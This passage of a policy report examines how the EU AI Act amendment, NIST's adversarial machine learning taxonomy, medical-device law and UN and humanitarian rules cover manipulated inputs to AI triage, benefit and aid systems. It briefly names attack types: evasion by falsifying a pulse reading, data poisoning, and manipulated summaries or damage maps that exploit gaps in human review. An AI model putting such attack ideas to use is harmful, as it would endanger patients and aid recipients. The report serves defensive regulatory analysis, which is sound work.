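The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates.

| System | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, such as benefit or triage systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| In use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
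| In use before then, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The regulated products in the second row include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Triage software could fall under both of the first two rows, since it may be both a triage system and a medical device. The amended article on dates has no separate rule for this case, so a supplier that waited until August 2028 to comply would be taking a legal risk.

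The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where this applies. Until it does, makers of AI medical devices can't be sure which rules on manipulated inputs they will have to follow.

### What counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, shows where the boundaries of the high-risk category may lie. Software is high-risk if it ranks applicants for income support or if it prioritises patients in an emergency department, even without making a diagnosis. A program that flags suspicious benefit applications for a caseworker is also high-risk, because a flag can delay or stop a payment. An agency that installs a detector to catch manipulation may therefore take on a second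 set of legal duties.

Article 15 does not cover some systems that attackers could exploit. The Commission treats general disaster forecasting as out of scope if it has no link to sending emergency services. Article 15 would then not apply to a manipulated storm forecast, even if an aid agency relied on it. A system that recommends where to send firefighters is covered, but one that only prepares information for a commander to confirm is exempt.

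The exemption for summaries is more worrying. The Commission exempts software that summarises medical reports for a caseworker who decides on healthcare benefits, on the grounds that the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports. The exemption is safe only if caseworkers read the reports, and a caseworker in a hurry may not look for what a manipulated summary leaves out.

These examples come from the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the Commission published in May. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, although national regulators will probably follow the Commission's view.

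### NIST and medical-device rules

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to the OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies. In these terms, altering a pulse reading to obtain a higher triage level is an evasion attack on a deployed model by someone who controls part of the input.

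The taxonomy creates no legal duties. Vassilev and colleagues intend it as a common language for later standards and practice guides. A hospital can give it legal force through a contract, for example by requiring a supplier to list the kinds of attack it tested, the access it gave the attacker and the results. Without such a list, a claim that a product is "robust" could mean only that it survived one weak attack.

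Medical device law imposes security duties on manufacturers. Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of internet-capable devices to plan for security flaws, provide updates and list the software components in each product. In a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the Food and Drug Administration named model evasion and data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider, but such guidance is not binding. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to address information security and set minimum standards for protection against unauthorised access.

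These rules can make it harder for malware to alter an X-ray on its way to a model. They do much less to stop a nurse from entering a false reading through the normal screen. They also don't apply to software that isn't a medical device, which may include a general-purpose chatbot that a patient consults at home.

### Aid outside the reach of national law

The AI Act applies to some organisations that work abroad, because it covers deployers established in the EU and exempts international organisations only for cooperation on law enforcement and justice. But the Annex III entry on benefits is limited to systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. That entry would probably not cover a European charity that uses a model to distribute its own money in another country, or a government outside the EU that selects recipients among its own residents, as Togo did.

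In 2022 the heads of UN organisations endorsed the *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System*, which include safety and security, human oversight and accountability. Managers can apply these principles to staff and projects. But a 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from legal process, so a person who loses food aid because of a manipulated model normally can't sue the agency and has to rely on the agency's internal complaints system.

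The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works in armed conflicts, has its own AI policy and similar immunity in many countries. National Red Cross and Red Crescent societies and ordinary charities usually have to obey local law, but a government at war may be unable or unwilling to enforce it. The National reports that 90% of aid workers in the field use whatever AI tools they can find, while fewer than a quarter of their employers have formal AI policies.

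Donors can fill part of this gap through their funding contracts. These could require source checks, random audits and an appeals process that can restore aid, and let donors withhold money from an agency that fails to provide them. Such terms would bind the agency but not an outside attacker. If a state or armed group falsified a damage map to keep relief away from a town, the most relevant law would be international humanitarian law, which requires the parties to a conflict to allow and facilitate impartial relief for civilians. No court appears to have applied this requirement to the manipulation of an AI system.
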